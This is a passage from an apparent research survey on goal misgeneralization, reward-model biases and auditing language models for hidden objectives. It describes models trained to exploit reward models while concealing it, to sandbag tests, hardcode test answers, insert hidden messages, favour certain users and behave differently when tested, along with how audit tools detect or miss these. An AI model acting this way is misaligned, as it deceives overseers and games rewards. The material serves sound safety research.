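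An agent's success rate can also hide its reliance on a proxy objective. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in the way. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it had partly learned the intended goal, and the 3.6-point difference may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters.

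Even when the failure is obvious, it can be unclear which proxy the agent has learned. An agent that runs to the end of a level may have learned to move right or to move toward the wall there. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues supported the first explanation. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward, unlike the part that chooses actions, had learned a proxy based on location. Someone who examined only the reward predictions could therefore have been wrong about what the agent would do.

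Langosco and colleagues found other proxies in mazes. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Unlike the lake, which is irrelevant to identifying a bird, keys are useful in this task until the agent has enough to open every chest.

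Varying the training levels helped, but some games needed more variation than others. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. In the maze with cheese in the corner, agents kept relying on its location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large area.

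Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without reward information from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and their algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate reward functions that agreed on the training levels but differed on the new ones. A person chose between them by looking at one typical image for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Like Lee and colleagues' method for cows and camels, this works only if the new data contain exceptions, which in this case are levels where the coin is away from the end.

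### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. In CoinRun training, reaching the coin ended the level, so the agent never stood at the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' test levels, the agent ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the wall. A test set assembled in advance, like a collection of X-rays, could miss this situation because only the agent's own mistake leads to it.

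An agent's errors can also be competent. Langosco and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent that has lost its skills in a new environment from one that uses them for the wrong goal. Their definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal $R$, and the second is its probability if the agent follows some rule $d$ that doesn't optimize for anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average, pursuing a goal explains its paths better than following a rule. An agent that falls into the first pit probably doesn't meet this definition, but one that avoids every pit on its way to the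 wrong place does. The second agent could be more dangerous because its skills let it reach much worse outcomes.

Optimization can also push a proxy far beyond its range in the training data. Suppose a program scores written answers by adding 0.2 points per paragraph to a quality score between 0 and 1. If people's answers have one to three paragraphs, length changes the score by at most 0.4, and the better answer usually scores higher. A language model trained to maximize this score could write 20 paragraphs and gain 3.8 points over a single paragraph, while better quality could add at most 1 point. Unlike an X-ray classifier, which can't give more patients a chest drain, a language model can add the rewarded feature to every answer.

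### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy even when some levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Suppose 1% of levels do, and the best policy earns a reward of 1 in every level. An agent that pursues the proxy might earn 1 in the other 99% of levels and 0 in the distinguishing ones, for an average of 0.99. If training stops once the average reward is within a tolerance of 0.02 of the best possible, it could stop with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that fully pursues the proxy can be approximately optimal in training whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but doesn't show that it will happen.

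Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, defined as the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In the example, regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in distinguishing ones, so a search for high regret would select only the latter. Simply searching for low reward could get stuck on unsolvable mazes, where no agent earns anything and regret is therefore zero. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret over all possible mixtures of levels is smallest:

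$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, the policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mixture it may meet after deployment, as long as all the levels were available to the search.

The method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance or identify the levels that distinguish it from the true goal. But it assumes that the agent can train on those levels and that the reward there reliably favors the true goal. For a classifier, the equivalent is having correct class labels on minority examples without knowing their groups. A game can supply the reward automatically. In real applications, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, the reward may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, because a designer who didn't anticipate them may not have specified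 what should happen.

Tests of the approach used three small maze games, with distinguishing levels making up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the training levels. In two of the games, agents given standard training pursued the proxy unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in general.

PLR, the simpler of the two search methods, saves the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also edits saved levels to create similar ones. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, both methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. If 1 in 100,000 levels were distinguishing, an ordinary test on 10,000 randomly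 chosen levels would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

Exact regret usually can't be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible reward. A practical substitute for that reward is the highest one the agent has ever earned in the level. This failed in the game with keys and chests, where an agent seldom earned a high reward by chance in distinguishing levels. The estimates of the best reward, and therefore of regret, were too low in those levels, so the search neglected them. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training.

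If no training level is distinguishing, PLR cannot find one. ACCEL can still succeed, but only if its edits can create such a level, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The designer must have made the relevant feature editable, although nobody needs to suspect that feature.

### Robots that follow the view and ignore the instruction

Some newer agents, called vision-language-action models, control a robot using camera images and an instruction in words, such as which bowl to pick up. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested whether such models guess the task from what they see. In their main simulation, each of two tasks always came with its own camera angle during training. For the test, they gave the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other.

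The shortcut rate is the percentage of all crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the view instead of the instructed one. Here, a trial counted as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. The table gives averages over three training runs for the largest difference in camera angle.

| Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate |
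|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

Success rates alone would not have revealed the difference between these models. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials but never went for the wrong bowl, so it had trouble with the new combination without taking the shortcut. The other models often performed the wrong task competently. All five trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether a model learned the shortcut.

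However, SmolVLA can still rely on spurious cues. Gerigk and colleagues trained models on a physical robot with each of two tasks paired with a cup color and a background. In trials that crossed these pairings, SmolVLA attempted the wrong task in 11 of 40 (27.5%), and the version with the older vision-language model did so in all 40. Each model was trained only once.

Gerigk and colleagues also developed a measure that doesn't require running the robot. Let $h$ be the model's average internal activation for a crossed pair of image and instruction. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average activation for the training pair with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{view}}$ the average for the training pair with the same view. The action margin is

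$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{view}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{view}}\rVert}.$$

If $h$ is 4 units from $c_{\text{task}}$ and 1 from $c_{\text{view}}$, and these two are 5 units apart, the margin is 0.6. A positive value means that the activations resemble the task suggested by the view more than the instructed one. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin and the shortcut rate had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.83.

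This measure can use the original training images, because only the instruction needs to change. Nobody has to name the visual cue, because a swapped instruction conflicts with everything in the image that predicts the task. The measure can therefore expose a shortcut even when the cue predicts the task in every training example. It works because the model receives the task as a separate input, which an X-ray classifier does not, and because both tasks are possible in the same scene.

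Gerigk and colleagues then trained the models to make the task harder to predict from the visual input, which reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its crossed success to 48%. The task could still be decoded from the image activations afterwards, so this is another case where a network still encoded a cue but mostly stopped using it. The method was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%.

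### When the shortcut becomes the reward

For language models, the reward often comes from another model. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one response, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. For a prompt $x$, it learns scores $r$ that minimize

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, for example, the model assigns a 73% probability to the human choice. When people usually prefer longer responses because they contain more information, the model can learn to reward length itself. Pairs in which the longer response is worse then form the minority group.

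Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five reward models on pairs of responses in which superficial style conflicts with the human preference. Accuracy ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%, and four of the five models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. BiasReducer reduces the weight that a reward model gives to features such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It raised average accuracy from 32.8% to about 51%, which is still little better than guessing. The method chooses which corrections to apply without knowing the preferred responses, but someone has to list the possible features first.

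### Patterns in preference data

Searching the preference data can suggest features for such a list. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK's search for correlations to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, without running a reward model. They treated each pair of chosen and rejected responses as an example and searched the benchmark's six parts separately.

| Part of the benchmark | Notable patterns |
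|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, mostly in rejected responses |
| Safety | Refusals, especially apologetic ones (odds ratio 161) |
| Ties | Length (odds ratio 2.0) |
| Math | An opening that sounds like a teacher |
| Factuality | Section headers |
| Precise instruction following | None |

An odds ratio of 161 is enormous compared with the 2.86 for negation in MNLI. The reported precision for apologetic refusals is 1.00, meaning that essentially every example with the pattern had the same label. (With no exceptions at all, the odds ratio would be infinite, so either the precision is rounded or the calculation includes a small correction.)

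This is strong evidence of a pattern in the data, but without a model to test, it doesn't show that a reward model relies on that pattern. A reward model trained on other data might ignore apologies. To test a particular model, one could delete "I'm sorry" from a refusal, keep the rest, and see whether the score falls.

The pattern may not be spurious either. Refusing is often the right response to a request for help with a dangerous act, and refusals often include an apology. Refusal language would then correlate with the label much as "awful" does with a negative film review, although the apology itself could still be unnecessary.

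The result for Focus also shows that a pattern in the data doesn't establish that a model relies on it. Reward models are known to favor long, heavily formatted responses, but in this part of the benchmark those features were mostly associated with rejection. A model with that bias would do badly here, while one that preferred short, plain answers could score well without judging their content. The lack of findings for precise instruction following is also ambiguous because, as Ravuru and Srivastava note, the data may contain no superficial patterns or only ones their code can't express.

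### Language models that look for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, test the reward model itself. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's preference for feature $A$ is the average difference

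$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{with }A})-r(x,y_{\text{without }A})\big].$$

The reward model's preference for a feature may be justified, so a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges which version is better. A feature counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is positive and the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The judge stands in for a person who decides whether the reliance is unwanted, so a bias goes undetected if the judge shares the reward model's mistaken preference.

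After each round, the method keeps the most promising features and asks a language model for variations. In prompts asking for the assistant's political opinions, one sampled response happened to contain a typing error, which led to an unexpected discovery:

| Round | Proposed feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | -0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | -0.76 | 0% |
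| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model did not favor errors or repeated words, but proposals of these features survived because the judge rated them very low. One variation on these proposals was a feature that the reward model did favor.

Wang and colleagues covered 20 kinds of prompt. They tested the final candidates on new prompts, used three models to rewrite the responses, and applied a strict correction for multiple testing. After removing duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind, they had 17 candidates from seven kinds of prompt. In a final test on held-out data, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

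Seven of the 17 candidates (41%) failed to replicate even after careful selection. They may not all be false alarms, because the last test required a lower p-value and an effect that held across different rewriting models. A candidate could also fail because the judge didn't clearly dislike it. Some judgments are also debatable. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice.

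Wang and colleagues tested what the search might miss by adding artificial biases to a reward model, such as a bonus for responses that open with "Sure" or "Certainly". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus, but it proposed the feature much less often when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had it. In the first round, the language model can propose only features that appear in the samples. Later variations can introduce other features, as with the triple spaces, but this partly depends on luck.

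### RewardExplainer and its failed explanations

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. For each pair, the explainer names features that might account for the difference. Another language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Explanations become good examples for further training if both scores change as expected, and bad examples otherwise.

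He and colleagues evaluated three explanations for each of 300 new pairs, using three reward models. The table gives the share that passed both edits. The ranges cover the three language models used as explainers.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork 1.7B | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of features | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer before feedback | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
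| RewardExplainer after feedback | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Feedback from the reward model helped, but more than half of the final explanations still failed at least one edit. GPT-4o's explanations, which nobody had checked against the reward model, failed nearly two thirds of the time. A plausible description of why a reward model prefers a response should therefore count only as a hypothesis.

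Passing both edits does not prove an explanation correct either. If any change in the right direction counted as a success, and irrelevant edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of wrong explanations would pass. The actual share may be lower, since even explanations from the fixed list passed less often than that. A correct explanation can also fail, because an edit may change the feature too little or the reward model may respond to another feature in its place.

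He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral to identify six possible ways to gain reward without improving the substance of a response: padding, polished or technical language, repeating the user's context, adding related topics, assertive wording, and adding precise uncertainty ranges. Their example of the last adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an estimate that a model's accuracy should be around 70%, although nothing in the prompt supports the added range. The explainer had been trained partly on data chosen to include known forms of reward hacking, so finding familiar forms is weak evidence that it could discover unfamiliar ones.

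To test whether the six features are useful for repairing the reward models, the researchers added them to rejected responses and retrained the models to keep preferring the better response. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, RM-Mistral's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain did not require knowing the features. The targeted data had a larger advantage on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

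### New and known biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models and found that earlier work had not eliminated the preferences for length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also report two new biases, involving the styles of particular language models and the order of answers.

| Bias | Reported by | New or known |
|---|---|---|
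| Length or padding | Fein and colleagues; He and colleagues | Known |
| Sycophancy | Fein and colleagues | Known |
| Overconfident or assertive wording | Fein and colleagues; He and colleagues | Known |
| Bold text, and lists in how-to answers | Wang and colleagues | Known |
| Invented but plausible details | Wang and colleagues | Known |
| Extra spaces between words | Wang and colleagues | New |
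| Styles of particular models | Fein and colleagues | New |
| Order of answers | Fein and colleagues | New |
| Unsupported uncertainty ranges | He and colleagues | More specific than the usual categories |

Some biases come from the pretrained language model rather than the preference data. *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* compared ten reward models and found that their preferences between human values depend on the language model from which each was built. Those built from Llama, for instance, favor "agency". A search of the preference data, like the one with UNMASK, can't find a bias that the language model had before it was trained on those data.

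### What the trained model picks up

A language model doesn't necessarily learn every bias of its reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the features they found are very unlike anything the language model would normally write. If the model never puts triple spaces between words, training can't reward it for doing so. A bias toward invented details is a more immediate concern, because language models already invent details.

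The strongest evidence that a reward model's bias carries over to the language model trained with it comes from changing the reward model and training again. Liu and colleagues used RM-Mistral to train two language models, one with its original scores and one with scores corrected by BiasReducer. The model trained with corrected scores was less sycophantic and less needlessly wordy, and an independent model rated the quality of the two as comparable.

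The cue can also be in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed demographic details that should not have affected the answer. Standard reinforcement learning made language models more helpful but also more sensitive to these details, partly because the reward model was sensitive to them. Existing multiple-choice tests missed differences that appeared only in freely written responses. Written responses can also conceal a bias. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a language model to exploit reward-model biases without disclosing it.

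## Auditing language models for unstated factors and hidden objectives

The reasoning that language models often write out before they answer can omit a factor that determined the answer, so reading it may not reveal their shortcuts. A bank that uses a language model to screen loan applications could read thousands of sensible paragraphs about income and debt without learning that a mention of religion changes some of the decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for such unstated factors by editing inputs in pairs.

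In their method, a language model first reads 30 inputs, three from each of ten clusters of similar inputs, and proposes factors that might affect the decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers, so it proposes factors that could plausibly matter in the task. It also writes instructions for adding each factor to an input and for removing it. Another language model then discards factors whose edits change too much else, which removed 42% of the candidates.

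The model under test then decides on both versions of each input. The method reports a factor if it shifts decisions in one direction and the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flips. A fact repeated from the application counts as cited only if the reasoning uses it to justify the decision.

### Counting flipped decisions

Suppose a model judges 100 loan applications, each with and without a sentence about the applicant's volunteer work. McNemar's test determines whether the shift in its judgments could be due to chance.

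| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 60 | 10 |
| Rejected with the sentence | 2 | 28 |

The model approves 70% of the applications with the sentence and 62% without it. McNemar's test ignores the 88 applications where the decision stayed the same. If the sentence had no effect, each of the 12 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is then

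$$2\times\frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}}=2\times\frac{66+12+1}{4096}\approx 0.039.$$

The same 8-point difference could also come from 30 flips in one direction and 22 in the other. The probability would then be about 0.33, because with 52 flips a gap of eight can easily arise by chance.

Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% significance level by the number of factors to account for testing many of them, so with 50 factors the threshold is 0.001. Splits of 10 to 2 and 11 to 1 would fail, but 12 to 0 would pass with a p-value of 0.0005. The method starts with 200 inputs and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a factor once the evidence is very strong or the factor has almost no chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the queries.

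### Factors in hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven language models from 2025 on choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to a university. The résumés came from an earlier study of bias, while the loan and admissions data were synthetic. The table shows the models' unstated preferences among applicants. The last column gives the range of shifts in acceptance rate, in percentage points.

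| Task | Inputs | Favored | Models | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| | | Names or other cues associated with Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| | | Spanish-language ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | 2,500 | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| | | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| | | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| | | English proficiency | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| | | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
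| Admissions | 1,500 | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| | | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Earlier manual studies had already found gender and race effects in hiring. On the same résumés, they measured shifts of 6 to 12 points. They also found that bias shrinks when a model reasons before answering, which may explain the smaller shifts here. Manual studies had not covered the other factors, which were Spanish-language ability, English proficiency and formal writing. The job description had no language requirement, and a follow-up test suggested that the preference for Spanish was partly ethnic or cultural, and not only a preference for multilingual candidates.

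Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. It mentioned religion in neither explanation. Across all the flipped decisions, it cited religion in its reasoning 12.4% of the time.

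The reported p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ over 2,500 applications implies roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some of these flips may come from randomness in the model's answers or from side effects of the edits. The evidence that religion affects decisions is therefore the imbalance across all the pairs, and a single flipped pair is only weak evidence that religion decided that applicant's case.

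Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. Only 67% of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues report have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which is odd because every effect passed a stricter significance test. The intervals may treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples. With 2,500 applications and an approval rate near 50%, such an interval extends 2.8 points on each side of the estimate, so it would include zero for a 2-point effect. For religion, an interval that accounts for the pairing would extend only about 1.5 points on each side.

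### Stated, denied or missed

The method can miss a factor that affects a model's decisions if the model mentions it, even only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentions demographics far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which the method counts as stating the factor. If the details affect Grok's decisions anyway, this reasoning is more misleading than not mentioning them, but the method still filters the factor out. Of 30 factors that the method reported for the other six models, it filtered out 10 for Grok because Grok mentioned them, and another 17 had no significant effect.

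A language model judges whether the reasoning cites a factor. On 100 samples, it agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, and in most of its errors it reported a citation where the annotators found none. The method is therefore more likely to miss an unstated factor than to falsely report one.

To check the whole procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias and either hide it or state it. The method reported 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always in the right direction, and none of the 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the program misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor. All 80 cases contained a bias, so the test doesn't show how often the method reports a factor that has no effect. The statistical correction limits chance findings but can't detect a flawed edit.

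Some edits are narrow, such as changing "Neil" to "Neila" on a résumé. Others produce unlikely people, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia, and a model might react to the odd combination rather than the religion. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that the direction of an effect can depend on the data. Every résumé was for a software engineering job, for instance, and the preference for women might differ for nursing jobs. They think such confounding is unlikely to explain everything, because every gender effect favored women, across three tasks and several developers' models.

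The results also vary between runs. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the method found the gender effect every time and the effect of English proficiency four times. A person still has to judge which factors are unwanted, because formal writing probably shouldn't affect a loan decision, but a university might reasonably consider it.

### The auditing game

Paired edits require something an editor can add to or remove from an input. They are less useful if a model has a goal that affects its answers to many kinds of input, such as making users emotionally attached to the model. Auditors have to start searching for such a goal with little idea of where it will appear.

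In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people can discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit its reward model and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In a later experiment, Taylor and colleagues trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and investigators couldn't identify them from inputs and outputs alone.

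Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model as the investigator and gave it 56 models to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviors, several of which are closer to habits than to objectives. Some behaviors, such as flattery or self-promotion, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the situation. One model favors Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, another inserts hidden messages when the context suggests it is generating training data, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI developer Anthropic.

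For each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues made four models by combining two ways of teaching the behavior with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. One way of teaching the behavior used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other, which follows Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, used 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior.

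The models often confessed to their behaviors when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues collected these confessions and had a language model rewrite them without the revealing parts. The weaker concealment training taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stronger version also taught it to avoid the original confessions. Both made confessions much rarer, but the models still showed the behaviors.

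### Success by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. The investigator could always chat with the model under audit and write that model's system prompt. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten predictions, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

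Three of the tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words the investigator chooses. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Text completion has the model continue plain text without the chat format. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes many different prompts, runs them and returns the results.

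| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

None of the five tools that used the model's internals did as well overall as the scaffolded tools. The five included sparse autoencoders, honesty steering and activation oracles. Honesty steering changes the model's activations by adding a direction associated with honest answers. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

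As a baseline for the success rates, always guessing flattery, self-promotion, emotional attachment and excessive deference to users would cover 4 of the 14 behaviors, or 29%, without any investigation. The investigator wasn't just guessing, since with chat alone it identified a model's concern for animal welfare, which isn't on that list, in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference in only 17. Like precision-at-10, the success rate ignores false findings, so a successful audit could include nine of them.

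### Why scaffolding helped

The scaffolded tools use the same techniques as the plain ones, so their advantage must come from how the techniques are applied. In two thirds of the audits where plain text completion was available, the investigator never used it. When the investigator had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the audited model would probably have written anyway. The helper model avoided both problems by automatically trying many different prompts.

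Scaffolded text completion also suited the many models that had learned their behavior from documents about themselves, since such a model may reproduce parts of those documents when it continues plain text. On these models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits with weaker concealment training and 82.6% with stronger. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations.

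User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, can expose a behavior that depends on who is asking. With chat alone, the investigator rarely discovered that a model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With user sampling, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared the feedback it gave people from different companies. Among models with weaker concealment training, this worked in 15 of 16 audits when the training used documents and in 14 of 16 when it used conversations.

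Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model criticized proposed AI regulations, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting with it. The investigator succeeded in 8 audits when sparse autoencoders gave it features related to AI governance and regulation to follow up, but in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

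A tool can find the right evidence without helping the investigator identify the hidden behavior. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Other tools led the investigator to follow false leads. For example, models under honesty steering often admitted to misconduct they hadn't been trained to commit.

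A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But better investigators may still not solve the hardest cases. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training, compared with 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker concealment training. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

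Madras and colleagues measured high false discovery rates for search methods including one from AuditBench. The e-value filter lowers these rates, but searches that used it ended with 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

### How hidden objectives differ from shortcuts

AuditBench has the same basic weakness as Waterbirds, because researchers planted the problem to be found. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. An objective that developed gradually over ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find. On the other hand, developers might not have trained such a model to conceal its objective.

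In other respects, finding a hidden objective is harder than finding a shortcut. An auditor can see and name the lake in a Waterbirds image, then mask it or replace it with a forest. A model that favors Russia's interests may do so in a policy discussion that never mentions Russia, so there may be nothing in the input to edit. Auditors also often have no correct answer to compare with the model's response, so they can't group its errors.

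A single response may not reveal a hidden behavior. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but each message could look normal alone. Even when summaries from Petri described the rising enthusiasm, the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

An investigator who has a specific suspicion can test for some hidden behaviors the same way as for shortcuts. To check for favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, one could submit flawed research proposals twice each, changing only the author's employer, and record whether the model recommends them. McNemar's test could then be applied to the paired results. Coming up with the suspicion is harder, and AuditBench mainly measures that step.

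### A developer's audit and its reviewers

Developers now have to judge whether their models have hidden objectives without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Each of the last three alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The report addresses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and lists among its limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

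Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

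Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not audit the models. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and also used nonpublic evidence and its own measurements of the model. Its main disagreement in that review was similar and concerned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was.

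Sensitivity matters because it determines how much reassurance an audit provides when it finds nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, and $s$ the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after it finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

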